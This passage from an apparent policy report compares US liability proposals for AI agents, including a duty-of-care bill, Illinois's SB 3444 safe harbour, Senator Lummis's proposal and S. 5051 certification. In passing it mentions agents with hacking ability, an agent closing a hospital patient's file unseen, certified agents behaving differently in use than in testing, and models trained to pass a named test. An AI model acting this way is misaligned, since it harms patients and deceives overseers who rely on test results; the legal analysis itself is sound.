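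Under this bill, a developer that never measured its agent's hacking ability could still be liable if a careful developer would have known about that ability. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about its agents' ability, because ExploitGym was designed to measure it, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would remove the need to prove that a human intended the attack, which is the main obstacle under the present Act. It would not help the hospital patient, whose injury involved no hacking.

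Criminal penalties are harder to justify when the standard is what a developer should have known. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, a severe punishment for a poor judgement about testing. The threat of prison might also give staff another reason not to write down their concerns.

The bill has not become law, and reports differ on whether it has been introduced. On 1 October 2026, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as upcoming. Later that day, Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the senators had introduced it. Hawley's news release says only that they "announced" it. According to Roll Call, Hawley's position is at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House.

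Other proposals would also set a duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft with one in March 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Senate negotiators were considering another such draft in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, so it might prevent states from using FLI's bill.

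### Safe harbours

Some bills would instead limit liability for developers that meet set conditions, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Under Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harm" if it had published the required safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage.

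SB 3444 and FLI's bill therefore treat similar disasters in opposite ways. If a careless but not reckless developer caused 150 deaths, it would have to pay under FLI's bill however good its testing had been, but could avoid liability under SB 3444 despite poor testing, provided it had published the documents. The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios* reported OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in April 2026, when the bill was still pending.

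A proposal from Senator Cynthia Lummis would affect the hospital patient more directly. It would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, in return for more transparency. NBC News reported that it would not protect developers that act recklessly or commit wilful misconduct. Lummis reasons that professionals are responsible for their own decisions. This reasoning makes sense if a doctor reads an AI system's advice and decides to follow it, but it makes much less sense if an agent closes a file that no doctor sees. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

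A federal bill on AI agents, S. 5051, would use certification more cautiously. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), approval by a recognised body would create a rebuttable presumption that a company had complied with the bill. An injured person could challenge that presumption with, for example, logs showing that the certified agent behaved differently in use.

Safe harbours are attractive because developers would know in advance what they had to do, which is not yet clear under negligence law. But a safe harbour that depends on publishing documents would reward paperwork, and one that depends on passing a named test would reward training the model to pass it. Legislatures could also offer less protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for research into combining different approaches to liability. One combination would make developers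 of the most dangerous agents pay compensation whatever care they took, but spare them punitive damages if they had tested in realistic conditions and reported what they found. Victims would receive the same compensation whether or not the developer had done this, and developers would still benefit from looking for problems before release.
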